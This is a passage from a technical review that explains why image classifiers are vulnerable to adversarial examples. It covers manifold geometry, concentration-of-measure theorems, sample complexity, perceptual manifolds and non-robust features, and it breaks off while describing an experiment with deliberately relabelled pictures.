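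The mechanism may also explain why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made networks more vulnerable by copying pixels. Copies of a pixel always have the same value, so the data don't vary in any direction that changes one copy and not another. Training cannot remove the random weight on those directions, and enlarging the image this way adds more such directions.

### A preference for solutions that are easy to attack

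Gradient descent can also produce a vulnerable network for reasons other than leftover starting weights. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi et al., 2023) studies data that form K well-separated clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres have length √n and are nearly at right angles. The networks again have one hidden layer, but both layers are trained.

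Many settings of the weights classify such data correctly, and gradient descent tends towards particular ones, a tendency called implicit bias. Earlier work had shown that the weights of these networks approach a solution, or at least a candidate solution, to the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example an output of at least 1 with the right sign. Frei and colleagues proved that with any such weights, the network classifies new examples well, however many units it has. They also proved that a perturbation of length about √(n/K) reverses nearly all the network's answers, provided that each class has a fair share of the clusters. With 100 clusters, that is about a tenth of the input's length, times a constant.

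They also constructed a robust network for the same data, with one unit per cluster. Each unit responds only to its own cluster, so near any example the output depends on a single direction, and an attacker needs a perturbation longer than √n/8. The trained networks, however, are sensitive to all K cluster directions at once, so small steps against each direction add up to a large change in the output, as in the linear account.

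Training on data with widely separated classes can still produce a vulnerable network, even when a robust network of the same kind exists. Here the vulnerability doesn't depend on the starting weights, so making them smaller wouldn't remove it. The proof applies to idealised training with infinitely small steps, continued until the direction of the weights converges.

### Experiments with a known manifold

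Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested whether codimension matters by using two concentric circles, with radii of 1 and 3, as the two classes. They sampled 1,000 training points on each circle and then added input dimensions in which every point had the value zero. The task stayed the same, but as they added more dimensions, the networks became steadily more vulnerable to one-step and multi-step gradient attacks, on average over 20 training runs.

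They also measured the angle between each FGSM perturbation and the directions perpendicular to the circle. At codimension 10, 97% of perturbations were within 10° of those directions, compared with about 41% of random perturbations. At codimension 500 the figure was 93%, but this is not very informative because nearly all random perturbations would also be within 10°. The perpendicular directions also include the straight line towards the other circle, so a small angle doesn't prove that the attack used the added dimensions.

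A second dataset consisted of two parallel flat squares at a distance of 2, so a point perturbed by less than 1 is always closer to its own class than to the other. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks adversarially with an L2 budget of 1 and still found adversarial examples within that budget, more easily as the codimension grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, made no errors on this data. Moving a point along a direction where the training data does not vary adds the same amount to its squared distance from every training example, so the nearest one stays the same. High codimension therefore helps an attacker only if the learning method produces a classifier whose output changes along such directions.

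In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a more realistic test from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. A program shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated each letter at random, so they knew the manifold exactly. They made adversarial examples with an ordinary gradient attack, then searched for the picture closest to each one that the program could produce from the same letter and font. This was almost always the original, so the perturbation had left the manifold nearly at right angles. That alone is weak evidence, because random noise would also have only about 9% of its length along the manifold's six directions.

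They then attacked the six numbers instead of the pixels. This was harder, but it produced misclassified pictures that were still good letters. To compare the two kinds of adversarial example, Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 pictures. With more data, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the ordinary attack succeeded almost as often as before. On-manifold examples therefore behave like the ordinary errors of a classifier that hasn't seen enough data, and off-manifold examples have some other cause. This is the strongest experimental evidence for treating the two separately. The pattern also held on real handwritten characters, and less clearly on pictures of clothing, where the researchers had to approximate the manifold with a generative model.

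Some adversarial examples lie on the data manifold. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Each sphere has a codimension of only 1, yet networks with very low error rates had adversarial examples on the spheres. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the spheres had too few training points, which would make these examples ordinary errors that more data would remove. Even so, adversarial examples do not require high codimension.

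### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that the boundary gets close to the data in two phases of training. First, it quickly moves towards the data manifold until the two almost coincide. Then, more slowly, it develops shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side. The paper compares the boundary to a thin metal sheet. Each misclassified example acts like a light hammer blow, and most blows push the sheet towards the manifold.

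On this account, pictures of a cat and a dog can be far apart along the manifold while the decision boundary passes just below one and just above the other. The network's output changes steeply at right angles to the manifold, so shallow dimples in the boundary are enough to give confident answers. An attacker can therefore cross the boundary by moving a picture a tiny distance up or down. The perturbation looks like noise because that direction has nothing to do with how dogs differ from cats.

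Adversarial training makes the dimples deeper. The boundary then has to bend more sharply between neighbouring examples of different classes, which would explain why robust networks are harder to train and less accurate on unaltered images. Once the dimples are deep enough, the best route across the boundary runs partly along the manifold, so the perturbation starts to look like the other class. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) similarly conjectures that adversarial training removes boundary tilting. In its experiments, training against stronger attacks brought adversarial examples closer to the data manifold.

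Shamir and colleagues illustrated the two phases by training small networks on data from a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The boundary approached the data within a few passes through the training set, and the dimples appeared later. Both examples have codimension 1, so the boundary can only be above or below the data. They don't show what happens when thousands of directions are perpendicular to the data.

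The dimpled manifold model and the subspace derivation also give different explanations for the steep slope. Shamir and colleagues think that the slope develops during training because it makes the data easier to fit. In the derivation, it comes from random weights that training doesn't change. Researchers could test this by measuring the slope off the manifold throughout training, since only the dimpled manifold model requires it to grow.

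### Real data and shared directions

Nobody knows the exact manifold of natural photographs, so any test on them depends on an approximation. For CIFAR-10, a flat subspace of 216 dimensions leaves out 5% of the variance. With a typical pixel spread of 0.25, this puts the average picture about 3 from the subspace, while the largest perturbation allowed by the usual L∞ budget has a length of 1.74. By this measure, the average picture is further from the approximate manifold than an attack would move it.

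However, natural variation outside the subspace is spread over 2,856 directions, averaging about 0.06 in each. A perturbation that puts its full length of 1.74 into one of them is far outside anything in the training data. This fits boundary tilting along low-variance directions better than it fits a proof that requires directions with no variance. Real pictures vary a little in every direction, so training does change the weights there, though slowly.

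Curvature causes a similar problem. A circle has one dimension but spans two, and a curved manifold with 20 dimensions could span all 3,072 input dimensions. Every direction would then be used by at least one training picture, so no part of the weights would be certain to keep its starting value. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

The experiments described here used images or simple geometric data, not sound. But some audio naturally lies exactly in a flat, lower-dimensional subspace. When speech recorded at 8,000 samples a second is converted to 16,000, the upper half of the frequency range stays empty, so half of the directions in the waveform space are unused. Experimenters can also synthesise sounds from a few known parameters.

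These explanations have the most trouble with transfer, where a perturbation built for one network also fools another. Two networks that start from different random weights have unrelated leftover weights. In 2,856 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a perturbation built from one network's leftover weights would affect the other network only about 2% as much. Leftover weights may make each network vulnerable, but they can't explain why the same perturbation fools both. The dimpled manifold model explains why different networks all have boundaries close to the data, but not why the same direction, out of thousands, would cross the boundary within a short distance in each network.

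In Frei and colleagues' proof for clustered data, the perturbation is a sum of the cluster centres, with plus signs for one class and minus signs for the other. Because it depends only on the data, the same perturbation fools every network that training could produce, whatever its starting weights. But the directions of the cluster centres also distinguish the classes, so this explanation does not rely on directions that the data leave unused.

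Stevinson and colleagues also trace transfer to the training data, but in their account the data acts by shaping how networks arrange their internal features. In their synthetic experiments, the success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98% as different networks' arrangements became more alike. Both results suggest that shared adversarial directions come from structure in the data that separate networks learn in similar ways. The decision boundary's closeness to the manifold can then explain why the perturbations are so small, but which ones the networks share depends on what they have learned.

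## High dimension and whether vulnerability is unavoidable

Some researchers suspect that adversarial examples follow from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, so no training method can remove them. In such a space, a region that holds only 1% of the volume can lie close to almost every point. If a classifier's errors fill a region like that, nearly every input has an error nearby, whatever the architecture. Several theorems make this argument precise, but they rely on assumptions about the data that real images may not meet.

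### Concentration of measure

Take a sphere of radius 1 and paint half of it red. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, 55% of the surface is either red or within 0.1 of the red half. In 500 dimensions the share is at least 94%, and in 3,072 dimensions it is everything except about a ten-millionth. The high-dimensional figures come from a bound that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) use in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* In n dimensions, the share of the sphere within ε of a half sphere is at least

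1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

For any other region that covers half the sphere, the points within a given distance of it cover at least as much of the sphere as they do for a hemisphere. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

This happens because the squared coordinates of a point on the sphere sum to 1, so each coordinate typically has a size of only 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Almost every point is therefore close to the edge of the red half, wherever that edge is. Smaller regions behave similarly. Each coordinate roughly follows a normal distribution, and 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. A round cap that covers 1% of the sphere therefore starts only 2.33/√n from the equator, which is 0.10 in 500 dimensions.

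### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues set their two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. But when they started from random points on the inner sphere and ran an attack that moved only along the sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

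Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit that holds for any model. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share μ of a normal distribution. The limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%. To double that distance, a model would have to cut its error rate to about one in 600,000. They then trained 60 networks with three architectures and various amounts of data, and the distances they measured were all close to the limit. On this task, networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed.

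The vulnerability is still avoidable in this case, because a perfect classifier exists. Gilmer and colleagues built a network whose hidden units square their inputs, so its output depends on a weighted sum of 500 squared coordinates. It makes no errors if every weight lies between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it learned such weights. With a million examples, 325 of the weights fell outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. The rate was so low because the wrong weights average out at a typical point, but an attacker looks for a point where they don't. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a method based on distances between points can also produce a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

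### What the impossibility theorems assume

The limit for the spheres applies only to classifiers that make some errors on ordinary inputs. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes such results from theorems that hold even for a classifier with no test errors.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) generalises the argument about errors to any space in which regions expand quickly. If a classifier errs on 1% of inputs in such a space, a small expansion of the error region covers half the space, and a second small expansion covers nearly all of it. The argument applies to lists of symbols as well as to pictures. If an input consists of n independent symbols, an attacker needs to change only about a constant times √n of them to cause an error in almost any input. But neighbouring words or pixels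 are not independent, so this result does not directly apply to them. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether natural pictures form a space in which regions expand quickly enough.

Shafahi and colleagues need no test errors, but they count any nearby point with a different label as an adversarial example, even if its true class has changed too. Their main theorem concerns pictures with n pixel values between 0 and 1. It applies to every class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the possible pictures. Let U be the class's highest probability density, where an even spread over all possible pictures would have density 1. A random picture from the class is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of a different label with a probability of at least

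1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

If a class spreads evenly over half of the space, U is 2, and a perturbation of length 1 is enough for more than 99.9% of its pictures. That is short, since two random points in 3,072 dimensions are typically about 23 apart.

However, the result depends heavily on the assumption about U. Suppose that the pixels of a class vary independently and evenly over half of the brightness range, which is still far more freely than the pixels of real pictures vary. U is then 2³⁰⁷², and the formula gives no guarantee until ε exceeds 18. Two random pictures from that class are only about 11 apart, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything about small perturbations.

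The theorem is also weak for the L∞ norm. If a classifier only checks whether the first pixel is brighter than 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change its answer on just 6% of random pictures, however many pixels they have. Shafahi and colleagues note that such examples make their L∞ bound nearly tight, so a better proof could not strengthen it much.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume instead that a smooth function g generates every picture from a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers. If changing this list by a distance r changes the picture by at most L·r, then for any classifier and any number of pixels, more than 80% of pictures lie within 2L of a picture that gets a different label. After rescaling, the typical picture has a length of about √d, so a perturbation of 2L is small relative to the picture if g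 is smooth and d is large.

Their theorem also covers transfer. Two classifiers that rarely disagree must share perturbations that change both their answers. This proves only that a shared perturbation exists, and doesn't explain why an attack computed on one network, without information about the other, would find it.

To see how much of the actual vulnerability this accounts for, Fawzi and colleagues estimated the limit for CIFAR-10 using a trained image generator with d = 100. They estimated that, for a quarter of pictures, any classifier's answer can be changed by some perturbation no longer than 10% of the picture's length. Perturbations of only 0.02% were enough for an ordinary network, and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The limit would therefore allow a network 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained one.

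### Whether real pictures meet the assumptions

Human vision is the simplest objection to the claim that vulnerability is unavoidable. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) points out that people classify pictures accurately and are hard to fool with small perturbations, so at least one robust classifier of natural pictures seems to exist. Fawzi and colleagues accept this tension and conclude that, if human vision really is robust, a smooth generator with very many independent inputs cannot describe natural images.

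Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts nearly all its probability into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This condition is not sufficient, because two classes could share the same small region. A robust classifier does exist if each class is concentrated in its own region and the regions stay mostly separate when expanded by twice the perturbation budget.

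One of their examples shows how such data avoid the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. On a sphere of radius 1, the first class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, with every distance from 0 to 0.1 equally likely. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary separates the two classes, and a perturbation of 0.01 can push only a tenth of the first class across it. In high dimensions, almost all of the second class is far from the boundary. The theorem guarantees nothing here because the density of the first class has no upper limit. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists, but they don't give a general way to find it.

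*Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) reaches a compatible result for data generated from a few hidden variables. The best possible classifier becomes more robust as the number of input dimensions grows relative to the number of hidden variables. In one example, an attacker needed a perturbation of length 22.6 with one hidden variable, 11 with ten and 7 with a hundred.

Shafahi and colleagues increased the number of pixels in MNIST digits without making the pictures more complex, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that this does not change the best achievable robustness, measured relative to the picture's length as a vector. Ordinary networks did become easier to attack, as they did when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues copied pixels, but adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts. CIFAR-10 pictures have nearly as many inputs as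 digits enlarged to 56 × 56 (3,072 and 3,136), yet the CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the data matters more than its dimension, and that asking whether adversarial examples are inevitable is ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the perturbation budget.

Researchers can also measure how far regions of real data expand. Gilmer and colleagues cut off the 1% of MNIST digits at one end of the direction in which digits vary most, and the resulting region was on average 6.59 from a digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. When they cut across a direction in which digits hardly vary, the region held only 0.01% of digits but was 0.084 away. The distance to an error therefore depends much more on where the errors lie than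 on how many there are, which fits boundary tilting better than an unavoidable limit.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched more systematically for error regions that grow as little as possible. For L∞ budgets, they covered dense clusters of pictures with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, a region containing 1.35% of the digits grew to contain 8.3%, close to the 10.7% on which an adversarially trained network failed. On CIFAR-10, with the usual budget of 8/255, a region containing 14% of the pictures grew to contain 29%, while a network with a similar error rate failed on 53%.

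Networks have improved since then. In the same experiments, a smaller CIFAR-10 region grew from 5.9% to 18.1%. The best model on RobustBench misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered pictures and 26.3% under attack, which is about eight points above that 18.1%. The true limit may be lower than 18%, because the search can miss better regions. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) describes a search that needs fewer samples, and *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, reports that later estimates raised the achievable robustness on both datasets. However, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the limit also depends on the labels, which these searches ignore. A region that expands slowly also may not match the errors of any classifier a network could learn.

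The standard CIFAR-10 network, an ordinary network with an error rate of about 5%, fails on every picture under attack, although the geometry of the data requires it to fail on at most 18%. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise judges that concentration of measure probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### The extra data that robust learning needs

A robust classifier may exist but be hard to learn from the available examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies this in a model with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each example is x = yθ + noise, where θ is a fixed list of n numbers of typical size 1. The noise in each entry has a standard deviation of c · n^(1/4), where c is a small constant.

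A learner can estimate θ by averaging y · x over N examples, and then use the estimate w as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new example from the class y = 1, the score w·x is about n, and a single training example is already enough for 99% accuracy. But that example's noise stays in w and makes the typical weight about c · n^(1/4). An attacker who may change every input by ε can therefore shift the score by about

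ε · n · c · n^(1/4) = cε · n^(5/4)

For large n, this is much larger than the score. Averaging over N examples divides the noise in w by √N, and the shift falls below n once N exceeds roughly c²ε²√n. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√n / log n examples, any algorithm's expected robust error is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

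So training a robust classifier on pictures with four times as many pixels takes about twice as many examples, though one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The vulnerability comes from estimation error and disappears with enough data, because a classifier that used θ itself would resist even large perturbations.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every input value is either 1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to 1 or −1 does not. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to a network made it almost as robust as the best defences of the time at a perturbation budget of 0.1.

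On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network classified all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so the overfitting mainly affected its robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues later trained robust networks successfully using synthetic images, which supports the view that a shortage of data was part of the problem.

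### Errors under random noise

The theorems about test error are hard to apply to natural images because nobody knows their distribution. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by adding Gaussian noise to one image at a time, so the distribution of the noisy versions of each image is known exactly.

If the boundary near a picture is flat and noise with standard deviation σ per pixel causes errors at a rate μ, the distance from the picture to the boundary is

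σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is about 0.23 in any number of dimensions. But the typical length of the noise, σ√n, grows from 0.17 in three dimensions to 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture. An error rate of 1% on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures therefore implies an adversarial example 24 times closer than a typical noisy picture.

Ford and colleagues checked this on ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most pictures lay close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

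They also compared the networks with a limit that holds for any model, whatever the shape of its boundary. The median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error is at most σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), and only a flat boundary reaches this limit. All five networks came close to it, so a network can become much more robust around noisy pictures only by making fewer errors on them.

These results explain, without assuming oddly shaped boundaries, why attacks succeed with perturbations so much smaller than noise. They don't explain why the boundary is close enough for noise to cause errors. For a linear classifier, the effects of noise and of an L2 attack both depend on the score's margin divided by the length of the weight vector, so the two kinds of error measure the same steepness. Experiments also conflict on whether training on noisy pictures is a remedy. Ford and colleagues found that it increased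 the average distance to the nearest error, whereas Sutton and colleagues found that it made little difference.

The formula doesn't depend on what the inputs represent, although Ford and colleagues tested only image networks. If the boundary is flat in the space of waveforms, the formula predicts that the adversarial perturbation for a one-second sound clip with 16,000 samples is about 35 decibels below noise that causes a 1% error rate.

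### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues also blame high dimension, but that of a network's perceptual manifold for a class. They define this as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to the class with a probability above 0.9. Natural cat pictures form a low-dimensional set, but if the inputs that a network confidently classifies as cats nearly fill the input space, every picture of a dog or a truck must be close to one of them.

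To sample from this set, they start with a picture of uniform random noise. They repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the probability of the chosen class, keeping pixel values between 0 and 1, and stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of many such samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

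(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If ten directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is 10. The other estimate comes from the nearest-neighbour method they used for natural pictures, which gives only a lower bound here.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural pictures of a class. The nearest-neighbour estimates were at least 500 and about 20, respectively. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch exponential misalignment because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension.

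They connect dimension to distance with a simplified model in which the manifold is a d-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The squared difference between two random pixel values averages 1/6. Each of the D − d directions that the ellipsoid lacks therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance. Within the ellipsoid's own directions, the random picture is about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the radius counts. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

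The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional manifolds that lie further from a random picture. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, and the squared distance from the starting noise rose from near zero to about 600. Samples from most networks looked like noise, but for a few classes in the most robust networks, with participation ratios of roughly 80 to 140, people could recognise a horse, a dog or a deer. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

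Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. They required a score of 0.6, twice what natural pictures typically get for a vague description. The samples for "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio above 135,000, out of 150,528 inputs. A control description, a string of random letters, gave an indistinguishable dimension.

### How much the measured dimension depends on the sampling

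Every perceptual manifold is full-dimensional by definition. A network's confidence changes continuously with its input, so if it is above 0.9 for one picture, it stays above 0.9 for small enough changes in all 3,072 directions. This is true of both robust and fragile networks. The estimates of 3,060 and 250 therefore describe how the samples spread out, which depends on how the researchers collected them.

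Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072. In a fragile network, a tiny change is enough to push the confidence above 0.9, so the search stops almost where it started and the samples keep the dimension of the noise. Salvatore and colleagues' other measurements fit this reading. For ordinary networks, the squared distance moved was near zero, the samples had the flat frequency spectrum of white noise, and their variances clustered around 0.1, close to the 1/12 of uniform noise.

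The measure therefore depends partly on the robustness it is supposed to explain. Pushing a noise image into a chosen class with as small a change as possible is nearly the same task as a targeted attack. The more robust the network, the further the samples have to move and the more of the noise's dimension they lose. The measure would therefore correlate somewhat with robust accuracy even if the shape of the manifold played no causal role.

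The fixed threshold of 0.9 also lengthens the search. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident on natural pictures, while robust ones are typically 60–70% confident on those they classify correctly, so a picture must be unusually extreme for a robust network to reach the threshold.

The ellipsoid model also doesn't produce distances as small as those of real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the longest perturbation that the usual L∞ budget allows on CIFAR-10. High dimension brings the ellipsoid closer, but whether it is close enough depends on its radii. The nonsense description is also inconclusive, because CLIP may have vast regions of confident matches for any text, or the samples may have kept the dimension of their starting noise.

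Salvatore and colleagues repeated the sampling for the truck class, starting from natural pictures instead of noise. The distances were slightly shorter and strongly correlated with the original ones, so starting from noise is a reasonable way to compare how easily networks can be pushed into a class. But this check supports only the distance measurement, not the dimension estimate. If a fragile network's samples start from natural pictures and hardly move, their participation ratio should be close to that of natural pictures, even though the manifold is the same.

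Two findings are harder to attribute to the sampling. In ordinary networks, confident examples of every class lie very close to random noise, and this is true wherever the search begins. The recognisable animals also show that the confident regions of some robust networks have structure that the noise lacked. A fairer estimate of dimension would let each sample move within the region until its position no longer depended on its starting point, and would set the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence. The same check would apply to perceptual manifolds for sound, where a search could start from noise, silence or recorded speech.

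## Non-robust features in the data

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that picture datasets contain many such patterns that are brittle, meaning that they predict the label on unaltered pictures but a tiny perturbation can reverse them. Suppose a faint pattern goes with aeroplanes in the training pictures, and a network learns this. An attacker who adds the pattern to a picture of a cat can then make the network call it an aeroplane.

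This idea could explain why training puts weight on directions that mean nothing to people, and why separately trained networks use the same directions. The explanations based on linearity and geometry leave both unexplained.

### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry a picture looks. They scale it to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Its usefulness is its correlation with the label:

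average of y · f(x)

Its robust usefulness is the correlation that remains after an attacker has perturbed every input in the worst possible way:

average of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ]

A feature is robust if its correlation with the label stays positive under attack. A useful, non-robust feature correlates positively with the label on ordinary inputs but negatively under attack. In this framework, a classifier adds up weighted features and takes the sign of the total. Ordinary training favours features only for their usefulness, so it also gives weight to non-robust ones, whereas adversarial training penalises them.

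Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the robust usefulness of linear features. Suppose f measures a picture's position along one direction, and pictures have a standard deviation of s in that direction. A perturbation with an L2 norm of ε can shift f by at most ε/s, so

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε/s

Suppose a linear feature has a usefulness of 0.3 and the budget is 0.5. Its robust usefulness is 0.2 if s, the spread of the data along the feature's direction, is 5, but −0.7 if s is 0.5. Usefulness can't exceed 1, so no linear feature is robust when s is smaller than the budget. CIFAR-10 has thousands of directions in which pictures vary by only about 0.06, so any linear feature along one of them is non-robust at the usual L2 budget of 0.5, however well it predicts the label.

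Goh looked for useful, non-robust features among the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. No single direction clearly qualified, because the least robust ones, which hold fine detail, were also the least useful. Adding up many of these weak features produced one that was both useful and non-robust. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a non-robust one unrelated to the label also produced such a feature. The mixture still correlates with the label, but an attacker can reverse that correlation by changing the unrelated part.

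In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) calls the definition of non-robust features vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural data. Evidence that brittle patterns predict anything therefore has to come from experiments rather than from the definition.

### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues use a simple model to show how the most accurate classifier can rely on a brittle feature. The inputs of the two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same variances. If the coordinates are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance.

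For example, let the first coordinate have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in the class y = 1, and let the second have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The weights are then 1 and 40. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right 84% of the time, and one that uses both is right 98.7% of the time. But the centre of each class is only 0.125 from the boundary when the classifier uses both coordinates, compared with 1 when it uses only the first, because small changes to the second coordinate have a large effect. The easily attacked coordinate is the better predictor here, whereas in Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary it carried no information about the class.

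Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for small L2 budgets, robust training learns the same means but replaces each variance v with

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ falls as the budget grows. If 1/λ is 0.1, the two variances become 1.19 and 0.117, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.85. The class centres are then 0.77 from the boundary, but accuracy falls to 86%. The angle between the weights and the line joining the two means also falls, from 83° to 40°. A perturbation against the robust classifier is therefore closer to a real move towards the other class, as it is for robust image networks.

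The model illustrates the idea but isn't evidence about real images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) warns that such results may not carry over. On a simple Gaussian problem, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even after training against an arbitrarily strong attacker, which doesn't happen on CIFAR-10. The loss of accuracy also isn't inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe another dataset on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training learns a fragile one.

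### A training set reduced to robust features

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They took an adversarially trained network and treated the outputs of its second-to-last layer as the robust features. For each training picture x, they picked another picture at random and altered it by gradient descent until its robust features nearly matched those of x. They gave the altered picture x's label. In the new dataset, the robust network's features still predict the label, but any other features should come from the randomly chosen picture and so should not predict the label.

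They trained a new network normally on this dataset and tested it on the original test pictures. As a control, they used the same method to build another dataset from the features of an ordinary network.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
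| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Changing only the training images made a network trained in the standard way considerably more robust, though much less so than adversarial training did. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same group infers that no standard ingredient of training, such as gradient descent or a particular architecture, makes networks vulnerable for every possible training set.

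Later tests weaken this result. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used AutoAttack to test networks trained on robust datasets and reported a robust accuracy of 12.4% at an L∞ budget of 4/255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured 2.0% at the usual budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

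Crawford and colleagues then used the network trained on the robust dataset to build another dataset. Its images looked like those made from an ordinary network. They conclude that non-robust features had re-emerged, because a dataset doesn't determine how a network detects the patterns in it. The experiment still shows that the training data affect robustness, but it doesn't show that the method removes every non-robust feature.

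### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

The second experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary pictures. It has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original pictures.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture, and perturb the picture with an L2 budget of 0.5 so that the network gives it that class.
3. Replace the correct label with the target class.
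4. Train a new network on these pictures, and test it on clean pictures with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. It might contain a picture of a cat labelled "deer", with a typical pixel value changed by only about two brightness levels out of 256.

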